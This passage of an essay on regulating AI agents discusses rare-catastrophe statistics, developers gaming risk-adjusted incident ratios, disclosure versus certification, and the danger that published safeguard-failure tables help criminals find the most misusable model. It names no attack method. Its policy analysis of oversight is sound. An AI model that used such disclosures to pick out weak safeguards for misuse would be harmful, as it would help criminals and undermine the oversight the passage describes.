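Risk adjustment needs a reference rate, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. If agents work 100 million hours without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million hours (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, there would be 30 catastrophes a year if the industry's agents worked a billion hours a year. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence about such rare events. Counting more frequent warning signs does not solve this, because nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

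Developers can also game the adjustment. In the earlier example, Developer A had 30 incidents when the formula predicted 28. If it reclassified 2 million of its low-risk hours as high-risk, the prediction would rise to 36 and its ratio would fall from 1.07 to 0.83. If its agents instead did 5 million more hours of trivial work without an incident, the prediction would rise to 38 and the ratio would fall to 0.79. Either change would make A look better than average without preventing any incidents.

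An outside evaluator could catch the reclassification by checking a random sample of the hours, much as Gujarat's regulators re-checked pollution readings. Trivial work is harder to deal with because the hours are real. Splitting low-risk use into finer categories would help, but each category would contain fewer incidents, so the results would be less certain. Publishing the unadjusted counts and hours beside the ratio lets others try different formulas and see whether the ranking changes.

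Detailed disclosure can also help attackers. A table showing how often each company's safeguards fail against each kind of attack would help buyers choose the model with the strongest safeguards, but criminals could also use it to find the model that is easiest to misuse. The EU's approach reduces this danger by giving the regulator full results and everyone else a summary. But the regulator then holds a list of every developer's weaknesses, which hackers would have a strong reason to steal.

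### An expert regulator and a hurried buyer

An expert regulator can do much more with disclosure than with a certificate. It can see whether a system barely met a threshold, test whether a developer's ratio depends on how it classified its hours, and set a stricter limit for hospitals than for bookshops. It can also notice if every developer is getting worse, which certificates would not reveal until systems began to fail. But it needs the power to check the figures and staff who understand them, and a regulator without either may do better to rely on a good certifier.

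The owner of a small accounting firm who has an afternoon to choose an AI agent won't read a 200-page report. If she looks only at incidents per million hours, she will choose Developer A over Developer B. A certificate for developers with a ratio below 1.2 would at least stop her from choosing one with a far worse record. Both A and B would get it, so she would not learn that B may be better. But with so few incidents, even an expert could not be sure of that. The certificate would serve her well if the certifier were strict and honest, but she can't easily check that.

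She could still benefit from disclosure without reading it. Her insurer could use the figures to set her premium, and a consumer magazine could turn them into a short label with the adjusted ratio, its margin of error and the number of serious incidents. Researchers could check whether certified systems have fewer incidents than others, so she would know whether to trust the certificate. None of them could do this from the certificate alone, because nobody can work out the detailed results from a pass.
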